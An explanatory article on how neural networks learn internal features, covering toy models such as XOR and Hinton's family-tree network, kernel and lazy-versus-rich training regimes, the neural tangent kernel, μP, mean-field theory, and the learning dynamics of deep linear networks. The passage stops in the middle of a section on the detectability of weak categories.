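# How neural networks learn internal features, and the toy models used to study it

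## What it means for a hidden neuron to learn a feature

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through one or more layers of simple units called neurons, and outputs a prediction. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. The training data pair each input with the right output but don't specify what a hidden neuron should respond to. Even so, after training, hidden neurons in an image network often respond to edges or textures. Researchers call this feature learning, and many think it explains much of neural networks' advantage over older methods. Commercial networks are far too large to follow this process neuron by neuron, so much of the theory comes from toy models, which are networks and tasks small enough to solve on paper or inspect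 completely.

### One neuron and its gradient

A hidden neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and their joint pattern of activity is that layer's representation of the input. With one hidden layer of H neurons and a single output, the whole network is

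f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_H σ(w_H·x)

Here wᵢ is the list of input weights of neuron i, wᵢ·x is its weighted sum, and aᵢ is the weight on its output. A neuron can also have a bias, which is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

Training starts from small random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, typically as the average of ½(y − f(x))², where y is the target. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Write r(x) = y − f(x) for the residual, the part of the target that the network does not yet predict. One line of calculus then gives the step for the input weights of neuron i, up to a constant:

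−∂L/∂wᵢ = average over x of [ r(x) · aᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x ]

The step is a weighted sum of the training inputs. An input's coefficient is positive if the prediction is too low and the neuron pushes the output up, or if the prediction is too high and the neuron pushes it down. So the neuron's weights move toward inputs on which more activity would reduce the residual and away from inputs on which it would increase the residual. Each coefficient also includes the slope σ′ as a factor, so a ReLU neuron gets no correction from inputs on which it is inactive.

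The other neurons appear in this formula only through r(x). *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) builds a theory of training on that fact. It defines a neuron's utility as the average product of the neuron's output and the residual. If the residual is held fixed, the step above is in the direction that increases utility fastest. Once a neuron grows enough to account for part of the target, the residual changes for all the others, and so does the direction that increases their utility fastest.

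Backpropagation carries the error back through the several layers of a deeper network. A hidden neuron's error signal is the slope of its nonlinearity times the sum of the error signals of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A computer can start at the output and work backwards, layer by layer, with about as much computation as making a prediction takes. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) derived the rule in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* and explained why the weights should start at random values. If all the weights start equal, hidden neurons with the same connections receive the same corrections and stay identical.

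### XOR by hand

The classic small task that needs a hidden layer is exclusive-or, or XOR, where the target is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A linear model computes v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + b and predicts 1 when the result is positive. Getting (0,0) right requires b ≤ 0. Getting (1,0) and (0,1) right requires v₁ + b > 0 and v₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives v₁ + v₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, v₁ + v₂ + b is at least as large and therefore also positive. The model then predicts 1 on (1,1), where the target is 0. Under squared error, the best linear model outputs ½ for every input.

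Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the XOR of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron outputs the number of inputs that are 1, and the second responds only when both are 1. The hidden layer maps (1,0) and (0,1) to the same point, and a linear readout now works.

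The gradient can produce a neuron like h₂. Suppose the rest of the network outputs ½ on all four inputs, so that the residual is +½ on (1,0) and (0,1) and −½ on (0,0) and (1,1). Take a ReLU neuron with an output weight of −1 whose starting weights make it very weakly active on (1,1) and inactive on the other three inputs. Only (1,1) contributes to the step in its input weights, by ¼ × (−½) × (−1) × (1,1) = (⅛, ⅛). Both input weights grow, so the neuron responds more strongly to the conjunction. If the output weight were +1, the step would have the opposite sign and the neuron would become inactive on (1,1) too.

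Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times. In one run, a network with a single hidden neuron and direct connections from input to output solved the task after 558 passes through the four patterns. Its hidden neuron learned to respond when neither input was on, roughly the mirror image of the solution they had drawn up by hand. The two runs that failed both used two hidden neurons and no direct connections, and got stuck with an output of 0.5 on two of the four patterns. Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, found that networks with more hidden neurons learned faster, with the average number of presentations falling from about 245 with two hidden neurons to about 120 with 32.

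### The family-tree experiment

The network sees all four possible XOR inputs during training, so none are left to test whether it generalises. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives a better-known demonstration, which Hinton describes at greater length in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). It uses two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relationships, such as father, niece and aunt, gave 104 facts of the form (person, relationship, person). The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third.

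Each person and each relationship had its own input neuron, so the input coding made every pair of people equally similar. The 24 person inputs fed only six hidden neurons, and the 12 relationship inputs fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of twelve, followed by a layer of six and then 24 outputs, one per person. Training ran for 1,500 passes over 100 of the 104 facts.

Afterwards, the researchers examined the weights into the six person neurons. One neuron mainly separated English from Italian people. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of these properties was explicit in the input. Most of the other neurons did not distinguish between nationalities, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same representation, and what the network learned about one tree carried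 over to the other.

No person neuron encoded sex, although it is the first property a human observer would list. Hinton suggested that this was because every relationship word in the list already determines the sex of the answer, so encoding the first person's sex would not help lower the loss. One of the six relationship neurons was devoted to predicting the sex of the answer.

On the four held-out facts, one run got all four right and a second run, from different random weights, got three. The test is tiny, but it is fair in one respect. In training, the first person in each held-out fact had appeared with other answers but never with the right one, so direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favoured wrong answers. The neurons were interpreted by eye, and all weights were steadily shrunk to make the pattern easier to see. Networks of this kind also generalised poorly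 when many facts were missing.

The 100 training facts don't strictly determine the other four. Many settings of the weights fit the 100 but give different answers for the rest, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on some of these settings rather than others. Part of the bias here came from the architecture, since with six neurons for 24 people, the network had to reuse its features across people. Part also came from the small random starting weights, the shrinkage of the weights and gradient descent itself.

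### Learners whose features stay fixed

Neither 1986 account compares the trained network with one whose hidden weights never change, so it is hard to tell how much learning the features contributed. Fixed features were the older practice. Perceptrons had "feature analysers" between input and output, but designers set the connections into them by hand, so "they do not learn representations", as Rumelhart and colleagues put it.

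A kernel method is the general form of such a learner. It uses features φ₁(x), φ₂(x), … chosen before training and learns only the coefficients in a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + …. With squared error, the loss is convex in these coefficients, so training can't get stuck as it did in the two XOR runs. The same predictor can also be written as a weighted sum of K(x, x′) over the training inputs x′, where K(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + … measures how similar two inputs are. Training changes the weights in this sum but not K, so the learner's inductive bias can be determined from K before training starts. The learner needs few examples for functions that K favours and many for the rest.

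The random-features method, the version closest to a neural network, draws the hidden weights at random, freezes them, and trains only the output weights. Even so, it solves XOR easily with enough random ReLU neurons, so XOR shows that a network needs a hidden layer but not that the layer needs training. Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2018) proved in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that random ReLU features are universally consistent, which means that with enough data and features their error approaches the lowest possible. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained only the last layer of a convolutional network and reached 96.8% test accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), compared with 99.1% when they trained all layers.

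Features chosen without knowledge of the target can be very inefficient. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows this for a very simple target, the output of one ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs. Such features must be exponentially many in the input dimension or have exponentially large weights, because a random direction in high dimensions is almost never close to the right one. Gradient training of a single neuron learns the same target fairly easily, since it can turn the neuron toward the right direction.

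### What counts as feature learning

Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is, or on what it means to learn one. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) warns in a footnote that different communities may mean different things by "feature", and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists a formal definition as an open problem. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing definitions into three families. The first takes features to be the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The second takes them to be the main patterns of variation in the last hidden layer. The third takes a feature to be a direction in the space of hidden activity, and a layer may hold more such directions than it has neurons, which is called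 superposition. A looser working definition is that a feature is a property of the input that some part of the representation tracks.

According to Simon and colleagues, everyone agrees that feature learning requires at least that the hidden activations on a given input change from their initial values. This excludes the lazy regime, in which the output changes but the hidden representation hardly does. The distinction is sharp only for infinitely wide networks. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that any network of finite width meets this requirement trivially, and that the size of the change is what matters in practice.

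A large change in the hidden layer does not show that a network has learned anything useful either. Nam and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a learning rate close to zero and strong weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. The similarity between the hidden layer's kernel before and after training fell from 1.0 to 0.20, but accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance for ten digits. They also shuffled all the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained an image classifier on it. The classifier memorised the training set and scored 9.5% on new images, against 95.0% for the same network trained with true labels. Yet the two networks scored almost the same (0.034 and 0.031) on the paper's own measure of how compactly the last hidden layer is organised around the network's outputs, where 0 is the most compact.

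In their third experiment, the features changed during training, and this made the network perform worse. The first ten pixels of each digit image encoded the true label during training and a random label at test time. The fully trained network learned to rely on those pixels and did badly on the test. A network with frozen hidden layers relied on the whole image and did better.

Göring and colleagues therefore measure usefulness separately, as the test error of the network's kernel, fixed at initialisation, minus the test error of the trained network. On staircase functions, artificial targets in which simple terms lead up to more complex ones, the trained network's error was orders of magnitude lower after roughly 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two had similar errors until about 10,000 examples. The amount of change in the kernel was a poor guide to this gap. On the staircase targets,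 the amount differed between true and shuffled labels before they rescaled the network's output, but rescaling removed that difference and hardly changed the test error.

Their argument relies heavily on shuffled labels, and one can object that a network that memorises random labels has also learned features useful for its task, since they lower its training loss. That seems right, but their main point still holds. Features can be useful for fitting the training data or for handling new inputs, and a measure of change doesn't show whether they are useful in either sense.

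Nobody has a full list of the properties that matter in natural images, so it is hard to check whether a network has found them. In a toy model, the researcher chooses the data and the target, and so knows in advance which properties matter. The researcher can then hold both fixed, vary one factor such as width or depth, and compare the network with a learner whose features cannot change. If that learner needs no more examples to reach the same accuracy, then the changes in the network's hidden neurons, however large, do not explain its performance.

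The choice of fixed-feature baseline matters. Freezing the hidden weights, as Nam and colleagues did, leaves one fixed feature per neuron in the last hidden layer. The kernel that Göring and colleagues used comes from a linear approximation to the whole network around its starting weights. It has one fixed feature for every weight and is usually harder to outperform. It also describes how some networks actually train, since a sufficiently wide network with a standard initialisation behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation during training.

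## Very wide networks: when hidden neurons change and when they stay put

A wide network can fit its training data while its hidden neurons hardly change. Whether this happens depends less on the width than on a constant that multiplies the network's output. For a hidden layer of N neurons, the two standard choices are 1/√N and 1/N. As N grows, the change in each neuron during training shrinks toward zero with 1/√N, but not with 1/N.

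### Two ways to scale the output

Take the network with one hidden layer from the previous section, which theorists call a two-layer network, and put a multiplier s in front of the sum:

f(x) = s · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

Suppose the inputs and starting weights are typically about 1 in size, and the output weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Before training, the N terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the size of their sum is about √N rather than N.

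During training, the N small changes in the output add up instead of canceling, because each neuron moves in the direction that reduces the residual, whatever the sign of its output weight. Each neuron's gradient step is the one given earlier, multiplied by s.

With s = 1/√N and a learning rate of 1, each neuron's gradient contains a factor of 1/√N, so its weights move by about 1/√N. The multiplier s scales the effect on the output by another factor of 1/√N, so each neuron changes the output by about 1/N. Together, the N neurons change it by about 1.

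With s = 1/N and the same learning rate, each neuron would move by only 1/N and the output would change by only 1/N, so training would barely progress. Raising the learning rate to N makes each neuron move by about 1. This changes each neuron's contribution by 1/N, and the output again changes by about 1.

For N = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the numbers are:

| | s = 1/√N | s = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
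| Output multiplier | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of each neuron's weights | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in each neuron's contribution | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |

With either multiplier, each neuron has to change the output by 0.0001, but with the larger one it moves only a hundredth as far to do so. In a network of 100 neurons, the movement under the larger multiplier would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the difference between the two multipliers is mild in narrow networks and grows with width. The multiplier in the first column leads to the lazy regime, and the one in the second column leads to the rich regime.

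### The neural tangent kernel

The linear approximation described earlier stays accurate throughout lazy training, and theorists call its kernel the neural tangent kernel. Its fixed features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. For the two-layer network with s = 1/√N, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = average over neurons of [ σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) + a²σ′(w·x)σ′(w·x′)(x·x′) ]

and the output at x changes at a rate equal to the average of K(x, x′)r(x′) over the training inputs x′. An error on one training input therefore changes the predictions on all the inputs that K counts as similar to it.

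K is an average over N neurons, so when N is large it is almost the same for every random draw of the starting weights. Each neuron moves by only about 1/√N during training, so K hardly changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved both facts for fully connected networks of any depth with a smooth nonlinearity, in the limit of infinite width. The limiting kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the scale of its starting weights.

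They also solved the training process for squared error. The kernel and the training inputs determine a set of patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with its own rate λ. The error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others. With λ = 1, less than 1% of the error is left at time 5, while with λ = 0.01 about 95% is left. The targets don't affect these rates. Even if the target depends on only one of a hundred input variables, a network in this limit can't learn faster by becoming more sensitive to that variable.

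The first term in K comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights. The second term does not vanish with width. Jacot and colleagues point out that individual hidden activations vary less as the layers widen, but that their collective variation remains significant and allows the lower layers to learn. Accounts of this limit often leave out the second term. The blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, for example, describes only the last layer's weights as changing noticeably. If that were true, K would contain only the first term, which is the kernel of the random-features method.

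### Lazy training at any width

The underlying cause of this behaviour is the scale of the model's output, not great width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any smooth model trains this way if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant α. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by about 1/α, and the model's output stays within about 1/α of the linear approximation. When α is large, the model reaches the targets before its weights have moved far enough to change its derivatives much.

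They measure this with the ratio of the initial distance to the targets times the curvature of the model to the square of its slope. Training is lazy when the ratio is much smaller than 1. For a two-layer network with N hidden neurons and multiplier s, the ratio is at most about 1/√N + 1/(Ns). With 10,000 neurons, this bound is 0.02 for s = 1/√N and about 1 for s = 1/N. The second choice is critical because training becomes lazy as the network widens if s shrinks more slowly than 1/N.

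The size of the starting weights has the same effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, so large starting weights also make training lazy. Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this with a "student" network trained on the outputs of a "teacher" with three ReLU neurons. The student's neurons turned toward the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but with large starting weights the student reached almost zero training loss after its weights had moved only slightly, and its neurons did not align with those directions. With 100 input dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights, then levelled off at the error of the linear approximation.

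Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiment and changed only the output multiplier. The student had 200 neurons and an output multiplier of α/200. With α = 0.1, its weights grew a lot and clustered around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Both runs used the same architecture, width and teacher, so none of these can explain the difference.

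These are small synthetic tasks, but Chizat and colleagues also trained deep convolutional networks of the kind used in computer vision. As they pushed these networks further into the lazy regime, the networks performed worse, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult high-dimensional tasks.

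### Can a kernel limit learn or transfer features?

In the infinite-width kernel limit, training does not change the function that each hidden neuron computes. A neuron that responds to cars after training must have responded to them before, which is very unlikely with random weights. This also seems to rule out transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one task with plenty of data and then fine-tune it on another with little. After the first task, the kernel is still the one set by the random starting weights, so the network starts the second task with the same measure of similarity between inputs as an untrained network.

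Researchers disagree about how much this argument proves. One objection is that if a feature is a direction in the space of hidden activity, many tiny changes can add up along that direction. If 10,000 neurons each change by 0.01, the vector of changes has length √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Activity along that vector's direction then changes by about 1, which is comparable to its typical starting value. The remark by Jacot and colleagues about collective variation supports this objection, and "no features change" is too strong if directions count as features.

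Such directions are exceptional, however. Activity along a random direction changes by only about 0.01, and so does the similarity of two inputs as measured by the whole hidden layer, which is the average over neurons of the product of each neuron's activations on the two inputs. The most obvious exceptional direction is the one the output weights already use, and the change along it is the hidden weights' contribution to the change in the output. These changes do not give a second task a better kernel.

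The other objection is that a fixed kernel still allows some transfer. Fine-tuning starts from the function learned on the first task, f_old, and this can speed up training. It can also affect the final answer, since many functions fit a small dataset and the starting point helps determine which one training reaches. This is correct, and for squared error the result has a simple form:

f_new = f_old + (the kernel method's fit to y_new − f_old)

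In the kernel limit, the first task helps only to the extent that f_old resembles the new target. Suppose both tasks depend on whether an image contains eyes. The first helps the second only if eyes affect the output in the same way in both. If the new target is the exact negative of the old one, the kernel method has to fit −2f_old and would do better starting from zero. A network that had learned an eye detector would only need to change the sign of an output weight. So the kernel limit can carry over predictions from one task to the next, but not features that the second task could use in a new way.

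Part of the disagreement is empirical. Kernel limits match ordinary networks on some simple tasks, and if they explained performance on the original task in general, it would be odd for transfer to rely on a completely different mechanism. The results on convolutional networks are evidence that they don't explain it in general. Simon and colleagues give further evidence, which is that kernel theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. They also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models is close to linear. This fits the argument about transfer quite well, because the relevant kernel is computed at the pretrained weights and so has already been shaped by pretraining. Fine-tuning can then use the pretrained features without changing them much.

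### Deeper networks and the maximal update parameterization

For a few years, theorists could analyse the 1/N limit only in two-layer networks. Geiger and colleagues in 2020, and Yang and Hu in 2021, extended it to networks of any depth. The resulting rules, called the maximal update parameterization (μP), specify how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should depend on width.

The same reasoning applies to the weights between two hidden layers. A neuron in the second hidden layer sums N inputs from the first. Its starting weights are random, so the terms mostly cancel, and weights of size 1/√N give a sum of about 1. Training changes these weights in line with the incoming activity, so the effects add up, and each change must be about 1/N to change the sum by about 1. With 10,000 neurons per layer, the starting weights are about 0.01 and the useful changes about 0.0001. Larger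 changes would make the activations grow without limit as the network widens, and smaller ones would leave the layer lazy. "Maximal" means that every layer changes as much as it can without becoming unstable.

Since the changes in activity no longer depend on width, a learning rate that works well in a narrow network also tends to work in a wide one. Developers can search for good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* describes this as perhaps the clearest practical application of modern deep learning theory. This reuse is indirect evidence about features, because it concerns the size of the changes in each layer and not what the neurons come to respond to.

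Yang experimented directly on the infinite-width limit and found that it learned nontrivial embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items such as words. The limit also outperformed both finite networks and the kernel limits. But it is very hard to compute, and the experiments covered only networks with very few layers or with linear activations.

Depth also requires a choice of scaling. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and these additions must shrink as the depth L grows for the network to have a stable infinite-depth limit. The running total changes smoothly from layer to layer if the additions are multiplied by 1/L, and moves more like a random walk if they are multiplied by 1/√L. Simon and colleagues report that Dey and colleagues (2025) found that transformers converge to qualitatively different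 solutions under the two scalings, and add that nobody yet knows which limit matters more.

### How neurons coordinate through the residual

With the multiplier 1/N, a two-layer network's output is an average over its neurons. In a very wide network, this average depends only on how the neurons' weights are distributed, so a theorist can track one distribution instead of N neurons. Physicists call this a mean-field description because it replaces the interactions between many particles with a single combined effect.

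For neurons, the combined effect is the residual. Removing one neuron out of 10,000 changes the output by about 0.0001, so each neuron responds to a residual that it barely affects. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren compare this to a bakery in an economy. The state of the economy affects whether the bakery survives, but one bakery closing hardly affects the economy, even though the economy consists of such businesses. The residual determines how the neurons are distributed, and neurons distributed in that way must produce the same residual.

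They tested this on a wide two-layer network with two inputs, unlimited training data and a bounded nonlinearity. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so a flat plot can show it as a point. After training, the points formed a clover leaf instead of the round cloud of a random initialisation. The researchers then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons from independent random starting weights. Each new neuron learned separately from the others, using the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. The new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them had a very similar loss to the frozen one.

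A control run used a frozen network closer to the kernel limit. The separately trained neurons did not line up with that network's neurons, so the agreement in the first run was not automatic. The test setting was favourable, with two input dimensions and one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the combined effect that a neuron responds to also includes the activity of other layers. In this case, at least, the neurons could divide up the task without interacting directly, because the residual carried all the necessary information about the other neurons.

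Neurons that are independent in this sense can still cooperate on a complicated computation, because they are independent only given their combined effect, which can itself be complicated. The essay *generalization and infinite width* describes neurons as having jobs. The weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is random, but its distribution depends on their jobs. If the network computes a logical circuit, there can be one job for each gate, with very many neurons doing each job.

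The essay explains a theorem, proved with Kaarel Hänni, about what such networks can learn. The theorem covers binary inputs and Bayesian learning, which draws a network at random from all weight settings, favouring those with small weights and a good fit to the data. Under the 1/N type of scaling, an infinitely wide network can learn a target from a polynomial number of examples if and only if a network of some polynomial width can. "Polynomial" here means growing like a fixed power of the input dimension d, rather than exponentially, like 2^d. Under the 1/√N type, some targets with a deep sequential structure require exponentially many examples at infinite width.

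Part of the proof replaces every hidden neuron with k copies and connects each copy in one layer to each copy in the next with the original weight divided by k. Every neuron then receives k copies of each input at 1/k of the strength, so its activity stays the same. There are k² times as many weights, but each weight's square is k² times smaller, so the sum of squared weights also stays the same. A narrow solution can therefore be made arbitrarily wide without being penalized more for its weights. In the other direction, a random sample of neurons from a wide network approximates the whole network, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample's size. The bounds get worse so quickly with depth that they are of little use beyond two or three layers.

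### Feature learning at finite width

The kernel limit takes width to infinity while everything else stays fixed. A real network may be far from that limit even with the 1/√N multiplier. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) develops a theory of two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added noise. The theory reduces to a kernel method at infinite width, but at finite width it predicts that the neurons abruptly align with the target.

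In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) estimate how many training examples such a change requires. They also use Bayesian learning as a stand-in for long training with noise and weight decay. They start from the probability that a network with random weights happens to match the target. This probability is tiny, and the data have to outweigh it, so the number of examples needed is at least proportional to its negative logarithm.

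Computing the probability exactly is rarely feasible, so the method is to compare a few ways in which a random network could match the target and find the most probable one. A layer can stay lazy, all its neurons can become somewhat more sensitive to one feature, or a few neurons can specialise strongly in that feature while the rest stay as they were. Each option requires a certain number of training examples, estimated up to constant factors.

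Suppose the target is a cubic polynomial of a single direction among d random inputs. If every layer stays lazy, the penalty is about d³. Now suppose the network has two hidden layers, where the first stays lazy and M of the N neurons in the second specialise in the relevant direction. Each specialised neuron adds a penalty of about d, and producing the right output then adds about N/M, since more specialised neurons make this easier. The total, Md + N/M, is smallest when M = √(N/d), where it is about 2√(Nd). For d = 100 and N = 10,000, this means 10 specialised neurons and a penalty of about 2,000, compared with 1,000,000 for the lazy solution. The lazy solution has the lower penalty only when N exceeds roughly d⁵, which is ten billion neurons in this example.

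In their experiments with two-layer networks, the number of specialised neurons did grow in proportion to √(N/d), and the number of examples needed grew in proportion to d. With two hidden layers, some first-layer neurons can instead specialise in the direction while all the second-layer neurons respond weakly to the cubic polynomial itself. The cost of this option is about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3), where N₁ and N₂ are the widths of the two layers. It rises with N₁, unlike the cost of specialising only in the second layer, so widening the first layer should move the specialised neurons from the first layer to the second. Rubin and colleagues observed this shift. For a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, they predicted that the number of examples needed would grow with the square root of the text's length instead of the length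 itself, and experiments agreed.

These estimates describe the end of training, not how long training takes. They are only lower bounds, and they can become uninformative under the 1/N scaling, where a network may fit its training set without learning the target. The specialised neurons are also a problem for mean-field theory, because its averages rely on many interchangeable neurons performing each function. If 10 neurons out of 10,000 account for most of the network's output, removing one of them is no longer a negligible change.

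## Deep linear networks and the order in which features are learned

A deep linear network has at least one hidden layer but no nonlinearity, so each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. Extra layers don't let it compute anything new, because multiplying the weight matrices together gives a single matrix that computes the same function. Saxe, in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, gives this as the reason for studying such networks, since any difference in how deep and shallow linear networks learn must come from depth. The difference is large, and simple enough that we can calculate when each feature will appear.

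### Why a linear network learns nonlinearly

The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. With a weight p into the hidden neuron and a weight q out of it, the output is qpx. Suppose the target is sx and the average of x² is 1. The loss is then ½(s − pq)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other weight. When both are close to zero, they hardly move, even though the error is at its largest. As they grow they speed each other up, until the remaining error s − pq becomes small. With a single weight b and no hidden neuron, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, and learning is fastest at the start.

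The quantity p² − q² stays constant during training, so weights that start close to zero end up almost equal in size. Setting p = q and writing a for the product pq gives

τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing toward a fixed limit. Its solution, starting from a₀, is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a full-sized network with two layers of weights can behave like many separate copies of this example. They assumed whitened inputs, which means that the input variables are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. The data then affect training only through the matrix Σ of correlations between inputs and target outputs. With W₁ for the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ for the weights out of it, training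 follows

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern v across the inputs to a pattern u across the outputs, and its singular value s measures the link's strength. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. If each mode also starts with its own direction in the space of hidden activity, at right angles to the others, the modes don't interact, and the strength of each one follows the formula for a(t) with its own value of s.

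Random starting weights don't meet this condition exactly, so the modes interfere with one another at first. Saxe and colleagues tested the effect by training a network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features. The formula was a good approximation, although interference delayed learning somewhat. A network with tanh neurons, whose response is S-shaped, learned in a similar way, but the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task.

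### Two modes

Take two modes with s = 4 and s = 1, both starting at a₀ = 0.001. A mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

which is about 1.04τ for the strong mode and 3.45τ for the weak one. The strong mode grows from 10% to 90% of its final strength between 0.76τ and 1.31τ. At that point the weak mode has reached only 1.4% of its own. The loss, ½(4 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)², drops from about 8.5 to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then drops to zero. In a network without a hidden layer, both modes reach half strength at about 0.69τ, and the loss curve has no plateau.

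Smaller starting weights make the plateaus longer because each mode appears later, but they have very little effect on how long the drops last. With a₀ equal to one millionth, the two modes reach half strength at 1.90τ and 6.91τ, while the time each takes to grow from 10% to 90% of full strength stays the same.

The same reasoning covers more layers. With D layers of weights, all equally strong, the equation becomes

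τ da/dt = D a^(2−2/D) (s − a)

At a = 0.001, the factor in front of (s − a) is 1 for one layer, 0.002 for two and 0.0003 for three, so the initial plateau gets longer with depth. The plateau also requires a small starting strength, because the factor is already large if the modes start at about 1. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST and found that the number of training steps rose with depth when they started from ordinary random weights, but was independent of depth when they started from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any signal.

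### Modes in the plants-and-animals dataset

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a dataset of four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) to show what the modes mean. Each item has its own input neuron, as in Hinton's family-tree network, and the network has to output that item's properties.

Suppose that all four items can grow, the two animals can move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Working out the singular value decomposition of this table by hand gives four modes:

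| What the mode represents | Singular value | Half strength, for a₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The animal–plant mode has positive input values for the canary and salmon and negative ones for the oak and rose. Its output values are positive for moving and negative for having roots. It is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because it accounts for differences across all four items and more of their properties. The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon.

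This order can produce temporary mistakes. The correct value for "salmon can fly" is 0, which is the sum of 0.25 from the shared mode, 0.25 from the animal–plant mode and −0.5 from the canary–salmon mode. A network that has learned only the two strongest modes would output 0.5. With a₀ = 0.001 the stages overlap, so the prediction peaks at about 0.38 before falling to zero. In a shallow network, all the modes grow in step and the three contributions cancel throughout training. Saxe and colleagues compared these mistakes to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones, which children can't have learned from direct experience.

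The analysis extends beyond a hand-made example to data in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally change along the way. In such data, broader distinctions have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them first. Infants also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, but the match is only qualitative. The order also depends on how common each pattern is in the data. An important distinction that affects few items and properties has a small singular value, so the network learns it late.

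Some patterns are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category in which K_o items tend to share K_f properties, hidden in a noisy table of N_o items and N_f properties. The network can detect it only if

SNR × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f) > 1

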